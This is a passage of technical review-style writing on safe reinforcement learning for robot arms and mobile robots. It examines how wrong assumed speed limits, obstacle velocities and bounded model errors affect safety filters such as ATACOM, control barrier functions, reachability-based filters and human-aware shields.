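The same calculation for all seven percentages in the experiment gives the following values, which describe the two-joint example and not the air hockey arm:

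| Assumed limit | Fastest safe command | Executed motion | Rise in constraint value per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.25, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.5) | 0 |
| 0.8 | (0.40, −0.8) | (0.40, −0.8) | 0 |
| 0.9 | (0.45, −0.9) | (0.45, −0.9) | 0 |
| 1.0 | (0.50, −1.0) | (0.50, −1.0) | 0 |
| 1.1 | (0.55, −1.1) | (0.55, −1.0) | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | (0.60, −1.2) | (0.60, −1.0) | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | (0.75, −1.5) | (0.75, −1.0) | 0.5 |

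Underestimating the maximum speed slows the arm but causes no error in direction, however large the underestimate, whereas overestimating it causes an error that grows with the overestimate. Below the line for 1.0, joint 1 also keeps getting faster, because truncation slows only joint 2. If the task depends on the speed of joint 1, performance continues to improve while the arm leaves the safe set.

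Truncation is sometimes harmless. If the policy's action is in the opposite direction, ATACOM outputs $(-0.75, 1.5)$ and the arm executes $(-0.75, 1)$. The constraint value then falls at 0.5 per second, so the arm moves away from the boundary. Truncation is dangerous only when the joint that reaches its limit was compensating for the others. An arm with an overestimated speed limit can therefore complete many episodes without a violation.

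ATACOM's contraction term, which pulls the arm back after a violation, reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Suppose the arm is past the boundary by an amount $e$. The term asks the two joints to lower the constraint value at a rate of $\lambda e$, with four fifths of the reduction coming from joint 1 and one fifth from joint 2. Joint 2 is already turning at its true limit, so its share is lost. The constraint value then changes at a rate of

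$$0.5 - 0.8\,\lambda e$$

and settles at $e = 0.625/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ per second, the arm stays about 0.06 past the boundary for as long as the policy asks for the same fast motion.

Instead of truncating each joint's command separately, the controller could divide the whole command $(0.75, -1.5)$ by 1.5, which gives $(0.5, -1)$. Both joints can execute this command, and it keeps the arm on the boundary. Scaling works in the air hockey task because the constraints depend only on the arm's own position, so a slower version of a safe movement is also safe. Scaling would not be enough if the robot had to move quickly to avoid something. All seven settings in the experiment used truncation, so the results do not show how many violations scaling would have prevented.

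The problem is easy to see in the code for *Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo, Bou-Ammar and Peters, 2021), an earlier version of ATACOM that commands accelerations instead of speeds. The program multiplies the policy's output, which lies between −1 and 1, by an assumed maximum acceleration. It then calculates a safe command and finally clips each joint's acceleration separately. It does not check afterwards whether the clipped command is still tangent to the constraint manifold.

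These results are consistent with the earlier example of a robot approaching a wall, because the two modelling errors have different effects. In that example, the gain was underestimated, so every command moved the robot further than the filter predicted, and it collided with the wall. In the air hockey experiment, the commands are joint speeds in physical units. The tracking controller aims for 0.5 radians per second when the command is 0.5, whatever maximum the nominal model contains. The assumed maximum speed therefore determines which commands ATACOM can issue but does not change the effect of commands within the true limit.

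### Accuracy and allowed speed

Liu and colleagues conclude that the correct model achieves a good trade-off between performance and safety. The return rose with the assumed speed across the range, which does not fit the idea that accuracy itself improves performance. If accuracy did improve performance, the return should be highest at the correct speed (100%) and fall on both sides.

In this experiment, the assumed maximum speed both describes what the arm can do and limits how fast the agent may try to move. Raising it from 50% to 100% makes the description more accurate and doubles the permitted speed. Raising it further, to 150%, permits faster commands but makes the description less accurate. Return rose in both cases, which suggests that it depended mainly on the permitted speed.

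When the assumed maximum speed is below the true limit, the nominal model has no large error for the commands that ATACOM issues. A designer could get nearly the same behaviour by using an exact model and limiting the policy to 80% of the arm's maximum speed. The lower return at 80% therefore comes from the speed restriction, and it makes little difference that a wrong parameter caused the restriction.

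Accuracy does matter when the assumed maximum speed is above the true limit, because the arm cannot fully execute the extra speed. While raising the setting up to the true limit gives the agent speed that the arm can deliver, raising it further adds speed only in the joints that are still below their limits and disrupts the coordination between joints that kept the arm safe.

The continued rise in return is less surprising given that the reward included no penalty for violations, so an increase in violations could not lower the return directly. The agent also trained with the truncation in place at every setting, so it could learn which outputs led to good shots after truncation, even if some of the resulting movements broke a constraint. With a large enough penalty for violations, the return might well have peaked near the 100% setting, but that peak would reflect the size of the penalty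 as well as the accuracy of the model.

Discounting also favours fast shots. Once the puck has passed a set line, the reward at each step is 1.5 times its forward speed. Over a fixed distance, a faster puck brings more reward per step but for fewer steps, so the total would be about the same at any speed without discounting. With discounting, the total is higher for a faster puck. The final reward for a puck in the goal is 150 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If a goal ends the episode, this reward adds 91 to the return when the puck arrives after 50 steps and 55 when it arrives after 100. The arm could therefore increase its return by hitting harder without scoring more often. The success rate does not favour fast shots in this way, and it rose too, so harder shots must also have scored more often.

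The violation rate was also measured during training, when an exploring agent tries many extreme actions, which are the ones the tracking controller has to truncate. A finished policy could therefore have a lower violation rate, but it could also have a higher one if it had learned to hit the puck at full speed in every episode.

A further experiment could separate the two roles. Every policy would be limited to 80% of the arm's true maximum speed, while the maximum assumed in the nominal model varied from 80% to 150% of the true value. The arm could then execute nearly all the commands, so if truncation explains the violations, they should hardly increase with the assumed maximum. An increase would mean that some other effect of the wrong model was responsible.

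The experiment varied one parameter of one robot in one simulated task. The asymmetry between high and low values comes from how the speed limit enters the calculation, and other parameters enter it differently. If the nominal model had the wrong forearm length, for instance, ATACOM would miscalculate the height of the mallet. Either an overestimate or an underestimate of the length could lead to contact with the table, depending on the arm's posture. The table also stands still, so the arm can always stay safe by stopping.

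The choice of method also matters. Liu and Tateo explain in a Robohub article that ATACOM ensures safety at each step and does not account for whole trajectories. It gets a new measurement every fiftieth of a second, so errors have little time to accumulate. A planner that looked one second ahead and assumed a top speed of 1.5 radians per second would predict a turn of up to 1.5 radians when the joint could turn by only 1, an error of up to about 29 degrees.

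In the slides for *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Liu lists full knowledge of the system's dynamics as a requirement of ATACOM. But the experiment suggests that a lower bound on the maximum joint speed is enough for safety in a task like this one, and that a more precise value mainly improves performance.

### When the speed limit is itself a constraint

The experiment's violation rate counts only position violations. A policy could command an impossible speed in every episode and still have a violation rate of zero, as long as truncation never moved the arm out of bounds.

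A competition at the NeurIPS 2023 machine learning conference used the same type of arm but counted such commands differently. Its organisers, Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024), describe it in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*. Each joint's commanded speed had to stay between a lower and an upper limit. In each episode, a team received three penalty points for moving the mallet outside its permitted region, two for exceeding a joint's range of angles and one for exceeding a joint's speed limit. Teams also received penalty points for slow computation. In the qualifying round of 1,000 episodes per task, a policy counted as deployable if it collected at most 500 penalty points.

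Under these rules, the command $(0.75, -1.5)$ in the two-joint example counts as a violation before the tracking controller truncates it. A policy that exceeded a speed limit once in every episode but was otherwise perfect would collect 1,000 points and fall into the middle category, "improvable". The same policy would have no violations by the measure used in the experiment on assumed speed.

The difference affects which assumed speed to choose. A designer might accept a slight overestimate in return for faster shots if only positions matter and small violations do little harm. But if excessive commands can damage the motors or cause an emergency stop, commanding a speed above the robot's true maximum is itself a violation.

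### A different mismatch on the real robot

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on a real KUKA arm. This is the policy whose success rate fell from 87% in simulation to 12% on the real robot. The main difficulty was that small errors spoiled the direction of its shots, which was unrelated to the assumed maximum speed. The shots were no slower on the real table, where Liu gives an average puck speed of 0.97 metres per second, compared with 0.92 in simulation.

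Uneven air flow, for example, made the puck drift more on the right side of the table than on the left. A more accurate joint speed limit in ATACOM would not have corrected such errors.

The finalists of the Robot Air Hockey Challenge had similar trouble. Liu, Günster and colleagues tried to prepare the teams for it by testing their entries in a modified simulator with lost observations, disturbances and altered dynamics. Even so, all three finalists did much worse on the real robot than in simulation. Their agents did play complete games after the organisers added another safety layer and helped tune the agents by hand.

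Liu and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by continuing to train on the real arm. They started from the policy trained in simulation because training from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours, including the time to reset the puck. The main obstacle was the value function. Its estimates of return came from the simulator and were badly wrong on the real table, so training the policy on them would quickly have made it worse.

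They therefore first collected 100 episodes with the existing policy. They used these episodes to retrain the value function while keeping the policy fixed, and only then trained both together. They ran the updates after each episode instead of after each step because the computer had to keep up with the arm in real time. To limit the influence of faulty measurements, they switched to an error measure that gives less weight to outliers. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt.

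Training lasted 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, with a test of 100 shots after every 500 episodes. In the first test the policy did worse than at the start, since the value function was still adapting. In the last test it scored on 71% of its shots. Chance could move a result from 100 shots by up to about 9 percentage points in either direction, so it cannot explain a rise from 12% to 71%. However, the result comes from one training run on one table.

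The largest violation in the tests, measured by how far the arm went past a constraint, stayed close to zero. The 0.1% in the simulated experiment is how often violations occurred. A few hundred test shots are also too few to detect a rate that low. If the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of episodes, 600 shots would pass without a violation more than half the time.

Higher speed did not go with higher success on the real table, as it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues compared the learned policy with a conventional planner. The planner hit the puck at an average of 1.23 metres per second and scored in 30% of attempts, while the learned policy averaged 0.97 metres per second and scored more than twice as often. Towards the end of training, the policy's success rate kept rising while its shots became slightly slower. The planner aimed for maximum speed and did not adapt to the puck's drift,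 whereas the policy received most of its reward for scoring. A higher assumed speed in ATACOM might therefore improve performance much less on hardware than it did in simulation.

Training on the real arm changed the policy and the value function but not ATACOM's nominal model. The success rate rose almost sixfold even though the model, which was already good enough to keep the arm safe, did not improve. Most of the errors that spoiled shots were too small to endanger the arm, but a shot that leaves the mallet a few degrees off course misses the goal.

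## Assumed speeds of obstacles and opponents

The air hockey arm could always stay safe by stopping, but a robot that stops in front of an approaching obstacle may still be hit. The nominal model then needs a value for the obstacle's speed, which the designer usually knows less well than the robot's own speed limit.

### Obstacle motion as drift

Liu and colleagues divide the state into a part $q$ that the robot controls directly, such as its own position, and a part $z$ that it does not, such as the position of a person or a vehicle. The constraint $k(q,z)$ can depend on both, so the drift $\psi$ towards the boundary gains a second term:

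$$\psi = J_q f(q) + J_z \dot z$$

Here $J_q$ and $J_z$ describe how $k$ changes with $q$ and $z$. The first term comes from the robot's dynamics, and the second from the obstacle's velocity $\dot z$. The controller needs only the obstacle's current velocity, not a model of why it moves.

A CBF filter contains the same term. In the earlier example of an obstacle that starts 0.2 away and moves 0.5 closer in each step, the filter made the robot retreat by 0.34. If the model treats the obstacle as stationary, the filter lets the robot advance by 0.16 and predicts a distance of 0.04. The true distance is −0.46, so the robot and the obstacle collide.

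ATACOM reacts more gradually. For an obstacle that approaches along a straight line, the drift-compensation term makes the robot retreat at a speed of

$$\frac{v}{1+\sigma(\mu)^2}$$

where $v$ is the obstacle's speed and $\mu$ is the slack. With $\sigma(\mu) = e^{4\mu}-1$, the robot retreats at 2% of the obstacle's speed when the slack is 0.5, at 40% when it is 0.2 and at 81% when it is 0.1. At the boundary it matches the obstacle's speed.

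If the model sets the obstacle's speed to zero, this retreat disappears. The robot still slows its own approach as the slack shrinks, but it does not back away until the obstacle has crossed the boundary and the contraction term takes over. With a true speed $v$ and an assumed speed $\hat v$, the violation settles at

$$e = \frac{v-\hat v}{\lambda}$$

For an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second and $\lambda = 10$ per second, that is 10 centimetres if the assumed speed is zero and 2 centimetres if it is 0.8. (The formula requires that the robot can retreat as fast as the obstacle advances.)

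Underestimating the speed of an approaching obstacle is dangerous, while overestimating it makes the robot back away sooner than it needs to. When an obstacle is moving away, overestimating its speed is the dangerous error. For example, a car that overestimates the speed of the truck ahead may close the gap too quickly. ATACOM avoids this error because it ignores drift away from the boundary, so it never relies on an obstacle continuing to retreat.

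Ignoring drift away from the boundary also improves performance. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot with a constant forward command and an obstacle that crossed its path. When the controller compensated for all drift, the robot followed the obstacle as it moved away, because the growing distance also counted as drift to cancel. When the controller compensated only for drift towards the boundary, the robot soon returned to its original direction.

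### ATACOM among moving obstacles

To measure the effect of the assumed velocity, Liu and colleagues placed a simulated robot on a plane with 2, 6 or 10 moving obstacles and a randomly placed target. The obstacles' top speed was 50%, 100% or 150% of the robot's. In one version of the test, each obstacle circled its starting point, and in the other, the obstacles moved at random. An episode succeeded if the robot reached the target within 1,000 steps without a collision.

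A hand-written policy, rather than a learned one, steered the robot straight towards the target with a command proportional to the remaining distance, and ATACOM converted the command into a safe one. ATACOM received the obstacles' exact velocities, velocities estimated from successive noisy positions, or velocities of zero. Each combination ran for 1,000 episodes, so chance could move a success rate by at most about 3 percentage points in either direction.

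The success rates for obstacles that moved in a fixed pattern were:

| Obstacle top speed, relative to robot | Number of obstacles | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | Assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
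| 150% | 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 150% | 6 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 150% | 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Better velocity information raised the success rate in every row. Extra permitted speed could explain the benefit of accuracy in the air hockey experiment, but not here, because the robot's own speed limit was the same in all three columns. The robot also reached the target sooner when the velocity information was more accurate. With ten slow obstacles, the average episode lasted 281 steps with exact velocities, 335 with estimates and 553 with velocities assumed to be zero.

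When the assumed velocity was zero, the number of obstacles mattered more than their speed. Tripling the speed of two obstacles lowered the success rate from 0.87 to 0.84, whereas going from two slow obstacles to ten lowered it to 0.55. Randomly moving obstacles were easier to avoid, and with ten fast ones the success rates were 0.96, 0.80 and 0.46.

The estimated velocities were inaccurate because Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the positions. Taking differences amplifies such noise. If a controller runs 100 times per second and subtracts two successive positions, the standard deviation of the velocity error is

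$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.03}{0.01} \approx 4.2 \text{ units of distance per second}$$

Comparing positions ten steps apart reduces this to 0.42, but the estimate then lags about a twentieth of a second behind the obstacle. The noise does not average out completely in ATACOM either, since the controller responds only to errors that make an obstacle seem to approach. When the obstacle's true speed is zero, the noise therefore makes the robot retreat on average, which may be one reason episodes with estimated velocities took longer.

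Knowing the obstacles' exact velocities did not guarantee success, and Liu and colleagues give two reasons. First, an obstacle with a top speed of 150% of the robot's can approach faster than the robot can retreat. If the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and an obstacle chases it at 1.5, a gap of 30 centimetres closes in 0.6 seconds. Second, with ten obstacles at the robot's own speed, several constraints can be active at once, and no available action may satisfy them all. Better velocity estimates solve neither problem, because both come from limits on the robot's actuation.

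A robot that planned further ahead might have avoided some of these situations by moving aside early. ATACOM considers only the current step, and the hand-written policy always heads for the target, so the robot did not do this. A learned policy could have done better by keeping away from crowded areas, or worse by exploring them.

The success rate does not separate collisions from episodes that ran out of time. With two slow obstacles and assumed velocities of zero, 13% of episodes failed and the average episode lasted 321 steps. If the failed episodes all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, the successful ones averaged about 220, close to the 234 steps the robot needed with exact velocities. The robot may therefore have got stuck in many of the failed episodes, which Liu and colleagues mention as a limitation of the method, although the figures would be the same if the simulation continued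 after a collision. With ten fast obstacles in a fixed pattern and assumed velocities of zero, however, 76% of episodes failed and the average episode lasted only 417 steps, so many of the failures must have come early.

### A filter with a margin for a faster pursuer

Liu and colleagues suggest reachability analysis when a one-step constraint is not enough. This method calculates the states from which a collision may become unavoidable within some period, given the worst that an opponent could do. The opponent's assumed speed then affects the whole prediction instead of a single step.

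Let $g(x)$ be positive in states without a collision and zero or negative in a collision, for example the distance between two aircraft minus the collision radius. The value function $V(\tau,x)$ is the lowest value that $g$ reaches during the next $\tau$ seconds if the robot makes the best possible moves and the opponent makes the most harmful ones. States with $V \le 0$ are unsafe, even if the two are still far apart. The exact value function satisfies

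$$\max\{\partial_\tau V - H(x,\nabla V),\; V - g(x)\} = 0, \qquad H(x,p) = \max_u \min_d \; p^\top f(x,u,d)$$

where $u$ is the robot's action and $d$ is the opponent's. The function $H$, called the Hamiltonian, is the rate of change of $V$ that the robot can secure against the opponent's worst move. The nominal model, including both top speeds, enters through $f$.

Solving this equation on a grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, so an earlier method, DeepReach, trains a neural network to approximate $V$. Its training penalises errors in both directions equally, and the network therefore classifies some unsafe states as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, changed the training so that the errors fall mostly on the cautious side. They require

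$$\partial_\tau V - \hat H(x,\nabla V) \le -\epsilon$$

where $\hat H$ comes from the nominal model. In effect, the filter allows for danger approaching at a speed $\epsilon$ higher than the model predicts. A second term in the training objective keeps the network from meeting this requirement trivially by calling every state unsafe.

Two theorems describe the effect of $\epsilon$. The first limits its cost. If the nominal model is correct, the exact solution with the margin lies below the true value by at most $\epsilon\tau$, so with a margin of 0.05 and a horizon of 1, the filter underestimates the closest distance by at most 0.05. The second theorem covers a wrong model. If the true and nominal Hamiltonians differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, then

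$$\partial_\tau V - H = (\partial_\tau V - \hat H) + (\hat H - H) \le -\epsilon + \epsilon = 0$$

This inequality, together with $V \le g$, is enough to keep $V$ at or below the true value, so every unsafe state is still classified as unsafe.

Givens and colleagues tested the second theorem in two versions of a simulated chase between two aircraft. The evader flies straight unless the filter classifies the state as unsafe and steers it away. They multiplied the pursuer's true speed by $1+M$ and the evader's by $1-M$, while the filter kept its nominal model. They trained separate filters with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10.

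Each filter's collision rate stayed roughly constant until $M$ was about equal to the filter's margin, then rose. The filter with no margin deteriorated almost as fast as DeepReach. These results agree with the theorem, but the theorem is stated in terms of mismatch in the Hamiltonian, so a 5% error in speed does not always require a margin of 0.05.

Suppose the model has both aircraft flying at 10 metres per second, and $V$ changes by 1 metre for each metre of separation. If $M$ is 0.05, a pursuer directly behind the evader flies at 10.5 metres per second and the evader at 9.5. The gap shrinks by 1 metre per second, although the model predicts no change, so the margin $\epsilon$ must be at least 1 metre per second. If the two fly head-on, the errors cancel and the closing speed is 20 metres per second in both the model and reality. Whether $M$ and $\epsilon$ match numerically therefore depends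 on the benchmark's scaled units.

The safe set's accuracy fell roughly linearly as the margin grew. Givens and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets, divided by their combined area or volume. In the three-variable version of the chase, a margin of 0.02 reduced accuracy from 0.962 to 0.929 and raised the share of safe states that the filter treated as unsafe from 0.35% to 0.71%.

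A designer could instead train an ordinary filter and raise its threshold so that it intervenes earlier. In the same three-variable chase, with a correct model and starting positions known to be safe, ConDR with a margin of 0.02 had no collisions against a pursuer that always turned towards the evader. Raising the threshold to 0.03 or more also eliminated collisions for DeepReach and a related method, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR. How much a filter's caution reduces performance thus depends on the states in which it is cautious, as well as on how cautious it is.

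The mismatch experiment did not test a pursuer that was slower than expected, because both changes made escape harder. The pursuer also chose its moves using the nominal model, and one that knew the true speeds might have caused more collisions. The theorem does not strictly apply to the trained networks, because they met the required inequality at most sampled points but not all. The main limitation is that the experiment tested a filter with a fixed controller and involved no reinforcement learning. It gives no return or task success rate, and a policy that learned alongside the filter might lead the aircraft into different states.

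### Worst-case speeds for people

A person's next movement is hard to predict, so designers of robots that work near people often assume only a maximum speed. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, a value taken from an international standard for the placement of safety equipment. Its safety filter, called a shield, ensures that a robot arm has stopped before a person could touch it.

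A learned policy chooses a new target position for the arm five times per second, and the shield checks the arm's motion 250 times per second. At each check, the shield plans one short step towards the target followed by a full stop. It then calculates the space the arm would pass through and all the space the person could reach in the meantime. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the shield approved at the previous check. The arm starts at rest, so an approved stop is always available.

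The assumed speed determines how much room the shield must leave the person. In this experiment each joint turned at up to 2 radians per second and could brake at 10 radians per second squared, so a stop from full speed took at least 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time. If the shield checked only once per action, instead of more often, it would also have to allow for the 0.2 seconds of the action, and the distance would double to 80 centimetres.

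Thumm and Althoff trained agents with and without the shield in a simulation that replayed the recorded movements of a person walking up to a table and working there. The arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person blocked. After training, both agents succeeded in about 65% of episodes, though the agent with the shield learned slightly more slowly. Dangerous collisions occurred in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it.

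On balance, the worst-case assumption therefore reduced task success little or not at all. Collisions ended some of the unshielded agent's episodes, while the shielded agent ran out of time in about 25% of its episodes, mostly because the person blocked the way. In another 10%, the recorded person walked into the stopped arm, a contact that the standard permits. A real person would probably have walked around it.

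In a second task, the shortest path to the goal always led through the person. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. It never learned to reach the goal. The shielded agent learned to go around the person. Because the shield kept episodes from ending in a collision, the agent had more opportunity to discover the detour.

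These comparisons measure the effect of the whole shield. Thumm and Althoff did not repeat them with an assumed speed of 1 or 3 metres per second, so the results do not show how much success would fall with each metre per second added to the assumed speed. The guarantee also depends on the assumed speed. Someone who snatches at a falling tool at 3 metres per second covers 60 centimetres while the arm brakes, 20 more than the shield allows for.

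Frequent stops cause problems that a success rate may not show. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) notes that sudden braking can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the machine, and that a robot needs time to recover from a full stop. The paper first tests a penalty for each intervention in a simulated navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while one of 0.1 made the agent neglect the task to avoid the shield. The paper then tests a method that checks each action in full before it begins and replaces it if it is likely to trigger a stop, either with a random action that passes the check or with a nearby safe one. Combined with the shield, this method produced capable policies with few interventions and no safety violations.

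Some tasks are impossible if the robot must stop before every contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning near people, therefore gives the shield a second mode for handing over objects, in which the robot slows to 5 millimetres per second before a possible contact. Agents learned to pick up and place objects with a success rate of nearly 100%, but no tested method taught them to take an object from a person. The successful agents also used the shield, so the failures may be due to the difficulty of the task rather than the shield.

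The clearest evidence on the cost of a worst-case speed comes from a robot without a learned policy. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, recorded six people doing five jobs at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated an arm that repeated a fixed pick-and-place motion among them. The safety methods based on reachability assumed that body parts approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second. The results give the share of the motion that the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safety system:

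| Safety method | Share of motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever a person is within 1.17 metres of the base | 6.8% |
| Stop just before any possible contact | 59.2% |
| Slow down before a possible contact, always assuming that the person could be trapped | 82.3% |
| Slow down before a possible contact, more strictly if the person could be trapped | 92.6% |

The last three methods assume the same human speed, but the work completed ranges from 59.2% to 92.6% because they differ in what the robot has to do when the prediction shows a possible contact. On a real arm, Thumm and colleagues measured 55.9% for stopping before contact and 93.7% for the most permissive method.

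The higher figures also depend on Thumm and colleagues' assumption that people do not actively move into a painful contact. The shield uses an assumed human speed of 1.6 metres per second to predict where contact could happen, but it calculates the contact force from the robot's motion alone. If someone swings an arm into the slowly moving robot, the impact can exceed the limit even if the person never moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.

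## Safety margins for a bounded model error and their cost

A safety margin, such as an assumed worst-case human speed, tightens a constraint enough to allow for an error in the model. Designers can add a margin for any model mismatch whose size has a known upper bound $\omega$. The margin protects the robot when the model is wrong, but it also rules out some safe actions. A filter with an exact model needs no margin, so it is a useful starting point for judging how much the margin restricts the robot.

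### Filtering with an exact model

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve. Its safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second is outside this set even before it crashes, because it can no longer stop in time. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe set. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

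The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics and rewards do not change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, which the agent must use during and after training. Under these conditions, the agent never leaves the safe set, however bad its policy is. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter, and the best policy it can find, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

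The last result comes from comparing two maximisations. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the filter's output when the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s')$ be the value of the next state. Then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\}$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action, but the filter outputs only safe ones. On the right, the agent chooses directly from the safe actions. Since a perfect filter can output every safe action, both maxima are taken over the same set of actions and are equal.

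The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may get less reward than the best policy overall. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a forbidden area, even a perfect filter forces a detour. A better model would not remove this loss, because it comes from the constraint. Model mismatch adds a further loss, because a filter without the exact dynamics cannot separate safe from unsafe actions precisely near the boundary. It must either block some safe actions or let some unsafe ones through.

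Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated two-wheeled car that drove to a goal among pillars in one task and circled quickly inside a square wall in the other. Their first filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered agent. The unfiltered agent's episodes ended at the first violation, so its training also discouraged violations.

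The second filter replaced the simulation with a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered agent had. On the circling task, the agent with this filter also earned a lower return than the agent with the simulating filter. Better prediction therefore improved both safety and return on that task, although the two filters differed in other ways.

### A margin in the barrier condition

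Suppose the true dynamics differ from the nominal model by an error $\epsilon$ whose size is at most $\omega$:

$$\dot s = f(s) + G(s)\,u + \epsilon, \qquad \|\epsilon\| \le \omega$$

The barrier $h$ then changes at the predicted rate plus $\nabla h^\top \epsilon$. In the worst case the error points straight towards the boundary and lowers this rate by $\omega\|\nabla h\|$. To keep the true rate at or above $-\alpha h$, the filter must therefore require

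$$\nabla h^\top \big(f(s) + G(s)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(s) + \omega\,\|\nabla h(s)\|$$

This is the robust CBF condition. If $h$ is the distance to a wall, the gradient has size 1, and the robot may approach at a predicted speed of at most $\alpha h - \omega$. That speed reaches zero at a distance of

$$h = \frac{\omega}{\alpha}$$

If the robot is any closer, the filter makes it retreat. With $\omega = 0.1$ metres per second and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall if the model is exact. It cannot stay at a goal closer than that, however well the policy is trained, because the filter overrides every proposed action that would keep it there.

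In a square room with sides of 2 metres and goals spread evenly over the floor, 19% of the goals lie within 10 centimetres of a wall. No policy could then have a success rate above 81%. The table gives the robot's final distance from the wall if it keeps driving towards it, with $\alpha = 1$ and a true error of at most 0.1 metres per second. Negative distances are collisions.

| Assumed $\omega$ (m/s) | Error pushes towards wall | No error | Error pushes away | Goals within reach, no error |
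|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 cm | 0 cm | 10 cm | 100% |
| 0.05 | −5 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 81% |
| 0.2 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | 64% |

In every row, the possible resting places span 20 centimetres. A margin moves this range away from the wall, but only a more accurate model can narrow it, by reducing the true error. Once the assumed $\omega$ covers the true error, increasing $\omega$ further makes more goals unreachable without preventing any more collisions.

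A margin also slows the robot on its way to goals it can still reach. Driving from 1 metre to 20 centimetres from the wall takes at least 1.6 seconds without a margin and 2.2 seconds with $\omega = 0.1$. For a goal 11 centimetres from the wall, the times are 2.2 and 4.5 seconds. If episodes end after 3 seconds, the robot with the margin fails to reach goals within about 14 centimetres of the wall, compared with 10 centimetres when there is no time limit.

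Narrow passages are harder still, because the robot must keep 10 centimetres from each side of a doorway. A robot 50 centimetres wide therefore needs an opening of at least 70 centimetres. In a narrower doorway, the filter's quadratic program has no solution, because the constraint for each side requires the robot to move towards the other side.

Raising $\alpha$ shrinks all these distances. With $\alpha = 5$ per second, the robot stops 2 centimetres from the wall for the same $\omega$. But at 20 centimetres from the wall, the filter lets the robot approach at 0.9 metres per second instead of 0.1, which is safe only if the motors can slow it quickly enough. The distance the robot must keep from the wall therefore depends on how quickly it can brake as well as on its model.

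### Robust barrier functions during training

The bound $\omega$ limits the error's size but ignores its direction. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use a set $D(s)$ of possible errors instead, which can lie more to one side. Their condition is

$$\nabla h^\top \big(f(s) + G(s)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(s)) - \min_{d \in D(s)} \nabla h^\top d$$

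If $D(s)$ is a box, the minimum is at one of its corners, so for a robot with three state variables the filter has to check only eight points. The box comes from fitting recorded motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

Accounting for the direction of the error can make the safety margin much smaller. Suppose a sloping floor pushes the robot away from a wall at between 0.08 and 0.1 metres per second. With $\alpha = 1$, a filter that uses only the error's maximum size of 0.1 metres per second stops the robot 18 to 20 centimetres from the wall. A filter that uses the correct range and direction lets the robot drive against the slope and stop within 2 centimetres of the wall.

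Emam and colleagues tested their filter on two simulated tasks. In the first, a wheeled robot drove to a goal between round obstacles, while a simulated slope changed its forward speed by up to 0.1. In the second, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a lane and had to stay at least 3.5 units from the cars next to it. The other cars accelerated 10% harder than commanded, an error that the agent's model did not include. No robot or car broke a constraint during the ten training runs for each method and task.

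All the methods they compared used the same robust filter, so the experiments do not show how many violations an ordinary filter would have allowed or how much the margin reduced return. The experiments do show that a filter can make learning harder. In the car task, it sometimes forced abrupt braking or acceleration, and an agent whose updates ignored these corrections failed to learn a useful policy in several runs. Agents that took the corrections into account learned much faster. Oh and colleagues' theorem concerns the policy an algorithm eventually reaches, so it does not rule out slow or failed learning in a finite training run.

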